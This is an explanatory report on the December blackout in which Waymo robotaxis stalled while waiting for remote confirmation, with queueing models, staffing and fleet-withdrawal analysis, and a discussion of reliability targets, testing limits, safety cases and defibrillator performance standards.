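At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for human confirmation rose far above usual, and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 encountered a disabled Waymo car on its way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

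Meanwhile, at 5:32, firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue. The city sent robotaxi companies an electronic message to avoid the area, then repeated it five minutes later. A Waymo car still blocked Grant Avenue completely and held up one of the fire crews. A dispatcher was on hold with Waymo at 5:45 and still on hold at 5:53.

Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. But suspending rides does not clear the streets, and the city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline. They spent 2 hours 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. They were handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

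### What the figures count

Waymo reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops. Under the Commission's definition, a stop counts if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. The average was about two stops per car. Some accounts confuse stops with cars. In its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, which is nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area.

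According to Waymo, the total may include stops with causes other than dark traffic lights, such as congestion, erratic drivers and routine events like waiting behind a stationary vehicle. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published days after the blackout, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. The software could clearly handle a dark light in most cases, but Waymo does not say in the post how long the cars waited before crossing.

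In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, whether after three minutes or fifty. In the rest, up to 64 by the city's calculation, someone had to fetch the car, although some of these cars had parked out of the way. Even if every stop had lasted two minutes, the total would be 53 hours. Waymo treats its detailed records of stops as confidential, so the city cannot check how long each one lasted or whether it blocked a route that ambulances use.

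The city's records probably miss many cases, because staff were busy with the emergency. They show 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews moved one of its cars, while the city found at least four. The agency also acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Its best evidence is the three fire-department cases with recorded times, in which the cars left responders worse off than they would have been without robotaxis on those streets.

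### How the queue grew

Each car's request for confirmation was reasonable on its own, because waiting a few seconds does little harm, while crossing wrongly could cause a crash. But all the cars sent their requests to the same pool of staff.

Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout and each meets a dark traffic signal every five minutes. Together they meet 800/5 = 160 signals a minute. If 30 remote staff each take 45 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 30/0.75 = 40 requests a minute.

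If the cars ask for help at 10% of signals, they send 16 requests a minute and the staff keep up. About 12 cars are stopped at any time while someone deals with their request.

If the cars ask at 30% of signals, they send 48 requests a minute at first. This is eight more than the staff can answer, so a queue forms. It does not grow forever, because a waiting car meets no new signals and therefore asks nothing new. The queue settles when the cars that are still moving send exactly 40 requests a minute:

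moving cars × 0.3 / 5 = 40

moving cars = 40 × 5 / 0.3 ≈ 667

The other 133 cars are standing still. Dividing the standing cars by the 40 answers a minute gives the average length of a stop, about 3 minutes 20 seconds. The same steps give the result for 60%:

| Signals at which cars ask | Requests a minute at first | Cars moving | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 788 | 12 | 45 seconds |
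| 30% | 48 | 667 | 133 | 3 min 20 s |
| 60% | 96 | 333 | 467 | 11 min 40 s |

The staff can keep up until the cars request help at about 25% of signals. A company that had only seen requests at 10% of signals would have had excellent average response times and no sign of a problem. Above about 25%, the queue grows quickly. At 60%, more than 300 cars would be stopped within about ten minutes.

When the cars send requests at 60% of signals, a fleet of about 363 would keep as many cars moving as the fleet of 800. The other 437 cars take up road space without moving any more passengers.

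The example ignores congestion and cars that resolve their requests themselves before anyone replies, which Waymo says happens with most requests, so real queues could be shorter or longer. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. A car that has received its answer still can't move if the car in front is waiting for one, so staff may need to free the cars in a particular order. Smith had also seen companies in the industry manage such queues badly, which can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

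The queue also affects when a machine should hand a decision to a person. A car that accounts only for its own wait will request help too often, because each request also delays every car behind it. In the example, one more request adds 1.5 seconds to each of those waits, or ten minutes in total if 400 cars are behind it. The longer the queue, the more uncertain a car should be before it requests help, and cars that still have to request it should wait outside the intersection if they can.

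### Remote staff

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent.

This ratio does not show whether there are enough agents, because agents respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. That also depends on how many requests each car makes and how long each one takes. If each request took 45 seconds (an invented figure), 70 agents could answer 93 requests a minute, or one from each car every 32 minutes.

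For some tasks the pool is smaller than 70. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, agents may handle only the kinds of request they are certified for. A specialist team based in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Since only about half the agents work in the United States, this team can have no more than about 35 people on duty to cover every city Waymo serves.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars, so outsiders cannot repeat the queue calculation with real numbers. Markey (2026) has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate.

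Waymo told the senator that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, and that it will adjust staffing to match. This makes sense on ordinary days, but it leaves less spare capacity for a blackout. Suppose the company in the example had cut its staff from 30 to 10 for this reason. If a blackout then caused its cars to request help at 30% of signals, 578 would stand still instead of 133. A company should base its staffing on the largest surge in requests it intends to handle, or keep fewer cars in the area.

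### Waymo's fixes and the city's reply

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. By its January filing, it had added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It had also added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so that they request confirmation less often.

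Marking the region should help a great deal. In the example, if marking reduced the share of signals at which cars ask from 60% to 10%, the staff would clear the backlog of 467 cars in about 15 minutes. Marking the region before the queue formed would prevent most of the backlog. But people would then check fewer crossings, including fewer of those where a police officer is directing traffic. Waymo's filing gives no test results for either change.

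Both fixes also apply only to dark traffic lights. Floods have since stopped Waymo cars at San Francisco intersections, and a blackout marker would not have prevented that. An alert based on the total load on remote staff would cover more kinds of emergency than one that counts a single type of request.

Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and it had already identified improvements. It also opposed a required response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and software improves.

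The city replied that it was more interested in preparing for larger fleets and larger emergencies, such as a major earthquake, than in assigning blame for December. It asked the state to require emergency plans suited to the size of each company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies on these plans, share data on stops, take part in exercises and update the plans as they expand.

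The city was asking for planning, which stays useful as the technology changes, though Waymo has a point that a detailed rule about dark signals would soon be out of date. The city also had evidence that voluntary improvement can be slow. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message, and six months later dispatchers were on hold again.

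The California Public Utilities Commission has so far done little about stops of this kind. In a letter of 14 August, it approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, allowing the company to serve a wider area and use a new vehicle (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft dated 4 September, covers exemptions, suspended permits, disclosure of operating conditions, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on stopped cars or emergency plans. The commissioners could vote on the draft on 8 October at the earliest, and the wider proceeding remains open.

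### Reducing shared dependencies

A team can start its plan by listing everything that all its machines rely on. In San Francisco, the blackout affected the traffic lights, Waymo's facilities and the city's emergency services on the same afternoon. At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the emergency hotline, so the cars' problem slowed the backup that responders used to report it.

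| What the fleet shares | How one event can affect many cars | Ways to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | Every car asks at once | Apply one answer to all cars at the same intersection; set a time limit for waiting |
| Emergency hotline | Calls increase as more cars block roads | Assign staff who do no other work |
| Mobile network | Cars lose advice and warnings together | Use a second network; build a fallback that needs no connection |
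| Depots | Cars cannot return or recharge | Use separate power supplies; agree on emergency parking places |
| Software and maps | Every car makes the same mistake | Give each update to a few cars first |

Backups help only if the same event does not overload or disable them all. Waymo has four remote-assistance centres in two countries, and if one fails, its work moves to the others. This protects well against a fire or power cut at one centre, but much less against a surge in requests, because the centres serve the same cars.

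The same exercise is useful for other emergency systems. If a fire service's drones all fly home when they lose radio contact, they may arrive at one small launch site together. If neighbouring control rooms use dispatch software from the same supplier, a faulty update could stop all of them at once, so none could take over another's calls. Staggering updates between neighbours would be a simple precaution.

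### Capping and withdrawing the fleet

The queue example also gives a limit on how many cars a company should have in an area:

most cars moving = answers per minute × minutes between signals / share of signals at which cars ask

If staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and each car drives five minutes between signals and requests help at 60% of them, staff can support at most 333 cars on the road that are not currently being helped. Staff are also helping 30 cars at any moment, which brings the fleet to 363.

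Zoox already does something similar. In its letter to Markey, the company says it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. The letter does not give the workload that would trigger this, so it is hard to tell how early Zoox would act.

A permanent cap based on the worst case would keep more than half of the 800 cars off the road every day because of an event that might happen once a year, and some people may depend on those rides. A cap that tightens when forecasters expect a storm, or when the electricity company warns of power cuts, would take away fewer rides. But some emergencies come without warning, so the car company also needs a trigger for withdrawing cars already on the road.

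Waymo had several warnings on 20 December before it suspended rides. Traffic lights were dark from noon, its facilities had lost power by 3 p.m., and dispatchers started calling the hotline at about the same time. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. That would be much too slow in the example, where hundreds of cars would be standing still after ten minutes.

The trigger should therefore be the load on staff, since waiting times hardly rise until staff are nearly at full capacity. A company might stop accepting new rides when requests reach half of what its staff can answer (20 a minute in the example) and start parking cars at 80% (32 a minute). These levels are starting points that the company should test against records of past surges. Someone on every shift should have the authority to start the withdrawal without finding a senior manager first.

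Withdrawing a fleet also takes planning. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. This was sensible because hundreds of cars driving to a depot together would add to the congestion. The company should agree with the city beforehand on places to park away from fire stations, hospitals and evacuation routes. Passengers need a safe place to get out, so cars with people in them may have to travel further than empty ones.

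A false alarm costs the company a few hours of fares and leaves some passengers looking for another way home. If the company withdraws its vehicles too late, they can block an ambulance, as happened in December. Other people bear most of the harm from a late withdrawal, while the company bears much of the loss from a false alarm, so a regulator has good reason to check where the company sets its trigger for withdrawing.

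### A working line for responders

Since July 2026, according to the California Legislature, the state has required companies to run a dedicated phone line for emergency responders and fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link. Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that companies must also answer responders' calls within 30 seconds.

A vehicle can keep blocking the road long after the company answers the call. In the ambulance case, city staff asked Waymo at 5:28 p.m. to move the vehicle, and 27 minutes later they were still asking when a field team would come. A company should therefore measure the time from the first call until the road is clear, and report the slowest cases as well as the average.

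Responders can sometimes move the car themselves, but this takes firefighters away from the fire. Waymo and city officials agreed at the hearing that companies rely too much on first responders to move cars. Companies could instead keep enough field crews near the cars, although the crews may also get stuck in a gridlocked city.

Remote driving is another option. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, its staff can drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort, so that nobody has to wait for a field worker. Waymo had a more limited tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training. Both methods need a good connection and an available operator, so neither should be the only plan.

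### Losing communications

The December blackout was only a partial test of lost communications, because the cars' requests still reached remote staff. Smith notes that if the wireless networks had failed completely, the cars could not have received any remote help.

Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. Motional and Nuro, two other driverless-car companies, also say their vehicles move to or remain in a safe state when the connection fails. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without human guidance, which may be difficult in the situation that made it need help.

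An autonomous system can also lose human help while its connection still works. In San Francisco, cars with a working connection stood at intersections because nobody was free to answer. A fallback that starts only when the connection drops would not have moved them. Aurora (2026) has a better requirement for its driverless trucks. If a remote specialist does not respond "for whatever reason", the truck has to stay safe on its own, for example by pulling off the freeway.

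A robotaxi company could adopt the same requirement and add a time limit. If no answer came within, say, 30 seconds, the car would cross if its own sensors showed the way was clear, and otherwise leave the intersection and park. The company would need to check that its cars can do this, because Aurora's letter gives no test results and a freeway shoulder is easier to find than a parking space in a jammed city.

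An earthquake could be much harder to handle than the blackout. The city expects that gas leaks might start fires and damage might close evacuation routes. If the mobile network is down, the city's messages telling cars to avoid an area won't reach them. The cars therefore need some instructions on board, such as a map of the evacuation routes and fire stations they must not block.

A rehearsal could begin as a tabletop exercise with the city's emergency managers, who have asked for one. The company could then disconnect 50 cars at once on closed streets with the traffic lights off, and count how many get clear of traffic and how many block each other. Testing the cars one at a time would not show how they compete for parking spaces. The rehearsal should also include reconnecting the cars, because 50 cars reconnected together may all request help at the same time. Reconnecting them in small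 groups would keep the number of requests to what the staff can answer.

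## Setting a reliability target and proving it

A rehearsal in which all 50 cars clear the road is encouraging, but it is a single event and does not show how often the plan would fail. Engineers count failures per hour for functions that work continuously, such as steering. That measure overstates the reliability of a function that waits for months and then has to work once. For example, a defibrillator that hangs on a wall for five years and fails the only time someone needs it has just one failure in about 44,000 hours.

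Engineers therefore judge a rarely needed function by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when needed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as an example. Autoland and a drone's parachute are the same kind of function.

### From tolerable harm to a target

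The target depends on how often the emergency happens and how often the team can tolerate a dangerous failure, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains:

probability of failure on demand = tolerable failures per year / demands per year

Suppose a service meets 40 relevant emergencies a year and will tolerate one dangerous failure in 25 years. It will meet 1,000 such emergencies in that time, so the target is one dangerous failure per 1,000 emergencies.

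IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronic systems, groups such targets into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. PR electronics, a manufacturer of industrial electronics, lists the ranges:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (rarely needed functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous functions) |
|---|---|---|
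| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The standard counts a function as rarely needed if it is needed no more than once a year. A single system that handles all 40 emergencies is therefore in the right-hand column, and its 0.04 failures a year, about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, put it in SIL 1. If the service spreads the same emergencies over 80 devices, each device acts once every two years on average. It then counts as rarely needed, and a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. A buyer who is offered "SIL 2" should ask which column the supplier used.

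For hardware, the probability is an average over time, because a part can break unnoticed between checks. If a battery dies once in 50 years on average and someone checks it every year, a dead battery goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the device is useless about 1% of the time. Monthly checks would reduce this to less than 0.1%. But a battery check cannot reveal a functional insufficiency, such as software that misreads smoke, and trials are needed to find out how often that happens.

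### What the standard allows for machine learning

IEC 61508 gives little guidance to a team using a learned model. The 2010 edition of its software part lists artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against that use from SIL 2 upwards. A newer companion, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is a technical report, so it gives guidance without setting requirements. It sorts AI technology into three groups, depending on whether existing safety standards can cover it, additional methods are needed, or no adequate methods are known. A large model that interprets camera images would be hard to place in the first group.

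For software, the standard recommends stricter development practices at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that the standard's users still had not agreed on what following those practices proves about a system's reliability. A SIL 3 certificate for software is therefore good evidence of careful work, but it does not mean that anyone has measured a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

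A common workaround is to claim a safety integrity level (SIL) for a conventional monitor rather than for the learned model, as in run-time assurance. This works only if the monitor can detect the hazard without relying on the learned model.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly for validation at SIL 4, although another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

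### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails each demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true probability is below *p*, the team needs enough trials that a system as bad as *p* would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

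The result is close to 3/p, which is easy to remember.

| Claim | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 40 emergencies a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29 | 9 months |
| Less than 1 in 100 | 299 | 7.5 years |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 years |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 749 years |

The service with a target of 1 in 1,000 would therefore need about 75 years of its own emergencies to prove that it meets the target. By the same formula, Autoland's one successful activation shows only that its probability of failure in real emergencies is below 95%, so the case for Autoland depends on its test landings.

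Good systems can also fail this test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the target, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. A team that wants a good chance of passing has to build a system much more reliable than it intends to claim.

### After a failure or an update

The team can still make its claim if one trial fails, but for a target of 1 in 1,000 it then needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. It has to decide in advance to allow for one failure. If it plans for none, has one, and only then extends the test to 4,740 trials, a system that fails exactly 1 in 1,000 times has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

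In practice, engineers fix a dangerous fault when they find one, so the test statistics they have gathered come from a different program than the repaired one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. They see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

Routine updates have the same effect. A robotaxi fleet that met 500 emergency scenes a quarter could collect 2,995 in 18 months. If the company changed its driving software every month, each version would meet only about 167 scenes, enough to support a claim of roughly 1 in 56. The company could argue that most of the software is unchanged, but it would need evidence that the change could not affect how the car behaves at a fire.

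Rerunning recorded cases on the new version recovers some of the lost evidence. This works well when the machine's actions could not have changed what was recorded. But if the new version brakes earlier than the car did in a recorded drive, the car's cameras would have captured different images from that moment on.

### Trials that resemble the demands

The formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future demands. Three thousand runs through the same training building are not 3,000 independent trials, because the robot faces the same stairs every time. Flawless trials also don't show how the robot would perform in kinds of incident that nobody has yet seen. If 15% of future incidents are of such kinds and the robot fails in all of them, it would fail at least 150 times as often as a target of 1 in 1,000 allows.

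Mechanical engineers can often gain confidence in a design by testing it under harsher conditions than they expect it to face, since a bridge that carries 60 tonnes will carry 40. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this seldom works for software, because software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events and there may be no measure of stress to increase. They also knew of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another.

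The team should first write down the mix of conditions it expects, such as the shares of calls that come at night, involve smoke or lose radio contact, and then draw the trials in those proportions. Engineers prefer to test the hardest cases, which is a good way to find faults but gives a biased estimate of how often the system will fail.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Some systems need far better than 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight-control system allowed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software does not wear out, so it may seem odd to give it a probability at all. But its inputs arrive unpredictably, and some of them expose its faults. If each input causes a failure with probability *p* and the program handles *K* inputs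 an hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

At ten inputs a second, *p* has to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Testing one copy until it failed once would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of *p*.

Finding and fixing bugs is also too slow to reach the target. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers fix the frequent faults early, and those that remain take longer and longer to appear. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults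 caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also stated the limit without choosing a confidence level. Someone who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure. An observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours to give the program an even chance of another billion. Littlewood and Strigini still thought the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours was reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

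Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive input, and it matters for emergencies. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from a million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because systems this slow are not usually real-time systems. The 16-day figure assumes that testers have about 14 million realistic inputs and know the correct answer for each.

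In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that how low a failure probability can be proved depends on the system and the evidence. They deny having proposed a universal ceiling of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though readers sometimes take the argument that way. Many emergency systems need a much less demanding target. Where the alternative is no rescue at all, a failure probability of 1 in 100 can be worthwhile, and a determined buyer can obtain the 299 successful trials needed to support it. The impossibility argument matters most when a supplier claims a tiny failure probability for a complex system that has hardly been in service.

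### Starting from what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they combine a limited prior belief with the trial results and assume the worst about everything else.

Suppose reviewers of a design are 90% sure that it fails no more than 1 time in 10,000. They have no view on the other 10%. The team wants to be 95% sure that it fails no more than 1 time in 1,000. The worst case consistent with the reviewers' belief is that the system, if good, fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 and, if bad, fails just over 1 time in 1,000, where it is hardest to catch. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence is at least:

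0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% at 830 trials instead of 2,995. If the reviewers had been only 50% sure, it would have taken about 3,270 trials, so the method would have saved nothing. The saving comes almost entirely from the reviewers' confidence, which needs its own justification. A company's good record provides only modest justification. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five successes.

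### Simulating rare failures

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its runs on days when nothing goes wrong. *Rare-event simulation* concentrates on the path to failure. One version divides that path into stages, such as smoke reaching the camera, the robot losing track of its position, and then the robot approaching a drop. It restarts many runs from each stage reached to estimate the chance of moving to the next, then multiplies these chances to estimate the chance of failure.

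In an idealised example, a mission fails only if it passes through five stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being reached from the one before, so the failure probability is 1 in 100,000. A thousand runs per stage, or 5,000 in total, would estimate this probability to within about 21% (one standard error). Simulating whole missions from the start would take around 2.2 million runs for the same precision.

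The method assumes that the simulator correctly models how each stage leads to the next. If the real robot fails because dust clogs a joint and the simulator has no dust, the estimate leaves that failure out, however many runs the team adds. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong, are correct.

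### Verified components and diverse backups

A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, which no test can. It suits small components, such as the monitor that switches a car to braking. But a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the scene of an emergency. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without those figures, it is hard to judge how much confidence a proof deserves.

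A *diverse backup* does the same job as the main system but has a different design. If each system failed 1 time in 100, and their failures were independent, both would fail together 1 time in 10,000. The team could then support that claim with 299 trials of each system, instead of 29,956 trials of both together.

Experiments contradict that assumption. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. Over a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. People make similar mistakes, but even systems with no mistakes in common can fail together because some situations are harder than others. Suppose 2% of scenes are smoky, and each of two camera systems fails in half of those and nowhere else, so each fails in 1% of all scenes. Even if their failures are independent within the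 smoky scenes, both systems fail in 0.5% of all scenes, which is 50 times the claimed 1 in 10,000.

Testing the two systems separately cannot reveal how likely they are to fail together. Butler and Finelli show that the overall failure probability depends directly on the probability of a joint failure, so the team has to measure it or justify an assumption about it. Smoke affects radar much less than cameras, so a radar backup should be more independent than a second camera model from another supplier. The team should still test both systems together in smoke.

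### Safety cases

Each kind of evidence has gaps, so developers increasingly combine them in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment but does not set a minimum level of performance.

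For a rescue drone, the main claim might be that it lands without hurting anyone in at least 99% of radio losses, in daylight and in winds up to a stated speed. The supporting claims could be that the drone detects the loss within two seconds, can identify clear ground, and has enough battery to last until it lands. The evidence would be timed tests for detection, 299 flights over varied ground for landing, and measurements on old batteries for power. The case should also state what would prove it wrong, such as a landing on someone the camera missed, and who watches for that once the drone is in service.

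A safety case relies on the assumptions that its claims together cover everything that matters and that each piece of evidence supports its claim. It is easy to overestimate the strength of the combined argument. If an argument depends on five assumptions and the team is 95% sure of each, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 75%. Littlewood and Strigini criticised most attempts to combine evidence as informal and unconvincing. When they worked through an example combining a good development record with a long test without failures, the result was better than either alone, but not dramatically so.

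Even so, a safety case gives an assessor specific claims to challenge, which a list of completed tests does not. It also lets a developer admit that the evidence supports only 1 in 100 so far. A regulator can then decide openly whether that risk is acceptable.

### The defibrillator standard

The automated external defibrillator (AED) is an example of an emergency machine with a workable reliability standard. In 1997 the American Heart Association set performance goals for its decision whether to shock. National and international standards also use these goals, according to *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010). The main international standard, IEC 60601-2-4 (third edition, IEC, 2010; amended 2018), includes requirements for the part of the device that recognises heart rhythms. In the United States, the Food and Drug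 Administration's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) requires makers to apply for approval before sale.

*Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) lists the goals, which use two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of rhythms needing a shock for which the device advises one, and *specificity* is the share of other rhythms for which it advises none. The table also shows how many error-free cases the trial formula would require, and how many cases one manufacturer says it tested, as reported in the manual section *ECG Analysis Algorithm Accuracy*.

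| Rhythm | Correct decision | Goal | Flawless cases for 95% confidence | Cases one maker tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | Shock | Over 90% | 29 | 536 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast beat) | Shock | Over 75% | 11 | 80 |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 299 | 2,210 |
| Flat line and other rhythms a shock would not help | No shock | Over 95% | 59 | 819 and 115, in two groups |

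Very weak fibrillation and slower tachycardia are intermediate rhythms, for which the benefit of a shock is less clear. The maker reports results from 69 cases of very weak fibrillation and 28 of slower tachycardia, but neither rhythm has a performance goal.

The defibrillator therefore has a modest reliability target, even though it is one of the most trusted emergency machines. The target allows it to miss up to 10% of fibrillation, which would put it in SIL 1, the least demanding level, and up to 25% of rapid tachycardia, which is too high a miss rate for any level. This is reasonable because without the device the patient would get no shock until an ambulance came.

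### Wrong shocks and missed shocks

A maker can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A device that advised a shock for everyone would never miss a fibrillating heart, but it would also advise shocking people who had only fainted. Krauthamer and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, explain that the goals weigh the risk and benefit of a shock for each rhythm. The goal for a normal rhythm is the strictest because a wrong shock could disrupt a heart that is working.

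After a missed shock, conventional defibrillators analyse the rhythm again following two minutes of chest compressions. Lim and colleagues cite research in which the chance of survival falls by 3–4% for each minute of delay while someone gives continuous compressions, and by 10–12% if nobody does. A miss therefore does harm but can often be corrected. The second analysis is not an independent trial, though, because a device that misclassified a rhythm once may misclassify it again.

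The right balance also depends on what proportion of patients need a shock. In one hospital study that Krauthamer and colleagues use, 23% of adults in apparent cardiac arrest had a rhythm that needed one. A device with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right 96.4% of the time when it advised a shock for these patients. If bystanders attached the same device to everyone who collapsed, and only 1% needed a shock, less than half of its shock advice would be correct.

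Rare errors of this kind do happen. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose lower heart chambers had stopped beating while the upper ones still produced small, irregular waves. The defibrillator mistook these waves for ventricular fibrillation and shocked him. It accepted waves as small as 0.08 millivolts, a lower threshold than other devices used.

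### How the devices perform in the field

The goals apply to clean recordings, but chest compressions distort the signal from real patients. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) studied a device that analyses the rhythm during compressions and, if a shock seems necessary, prompts the rescuer to pause for a five-second check. The Paris Fire Brigade used the device on the study's 285 patients in 2021 and early 2022. Three emergency physicians labelled the recordings. The first author worked for the device's maker.

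The device advised a shock in 657 of 692 analyses of ventricular fibrillation (94.9%). It correctly advised no shock in 617 of 619 flat lines and 1,077 of 1,085 other abnormal rhythms. The analysis during compressions alone was right for only 86.5% of flat lines, below the 95% goal, but the check during the pause corrected all of those errors. However, 28% of the patients who had an analysis during compressions had at least one needless pause, typically of ten seconds. Responding mildly to an uncertain alarm and then taking a better measurement worked well here.

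Two of the results look stronger than they are. All 16 analyses of a normal rhythm were correct, and the study gives 100% as both the result and its lower confidence limit. But 16 correct analyses, even if independent, are consistent with a true specificity as low as about 87% at the same 90% confidence level. The device also recognised ventricular fibrillation in all 283 standard analyses where it was present, meaning the first analysis and those after a full two minutes of compressions. This count excludes the five-second checks, which missed 6 of 380 cases. The study also enrolled only patients for whom the device had advised a shock at the first analysis, so the data leave out any patient whose fibrillation it missed at that point.

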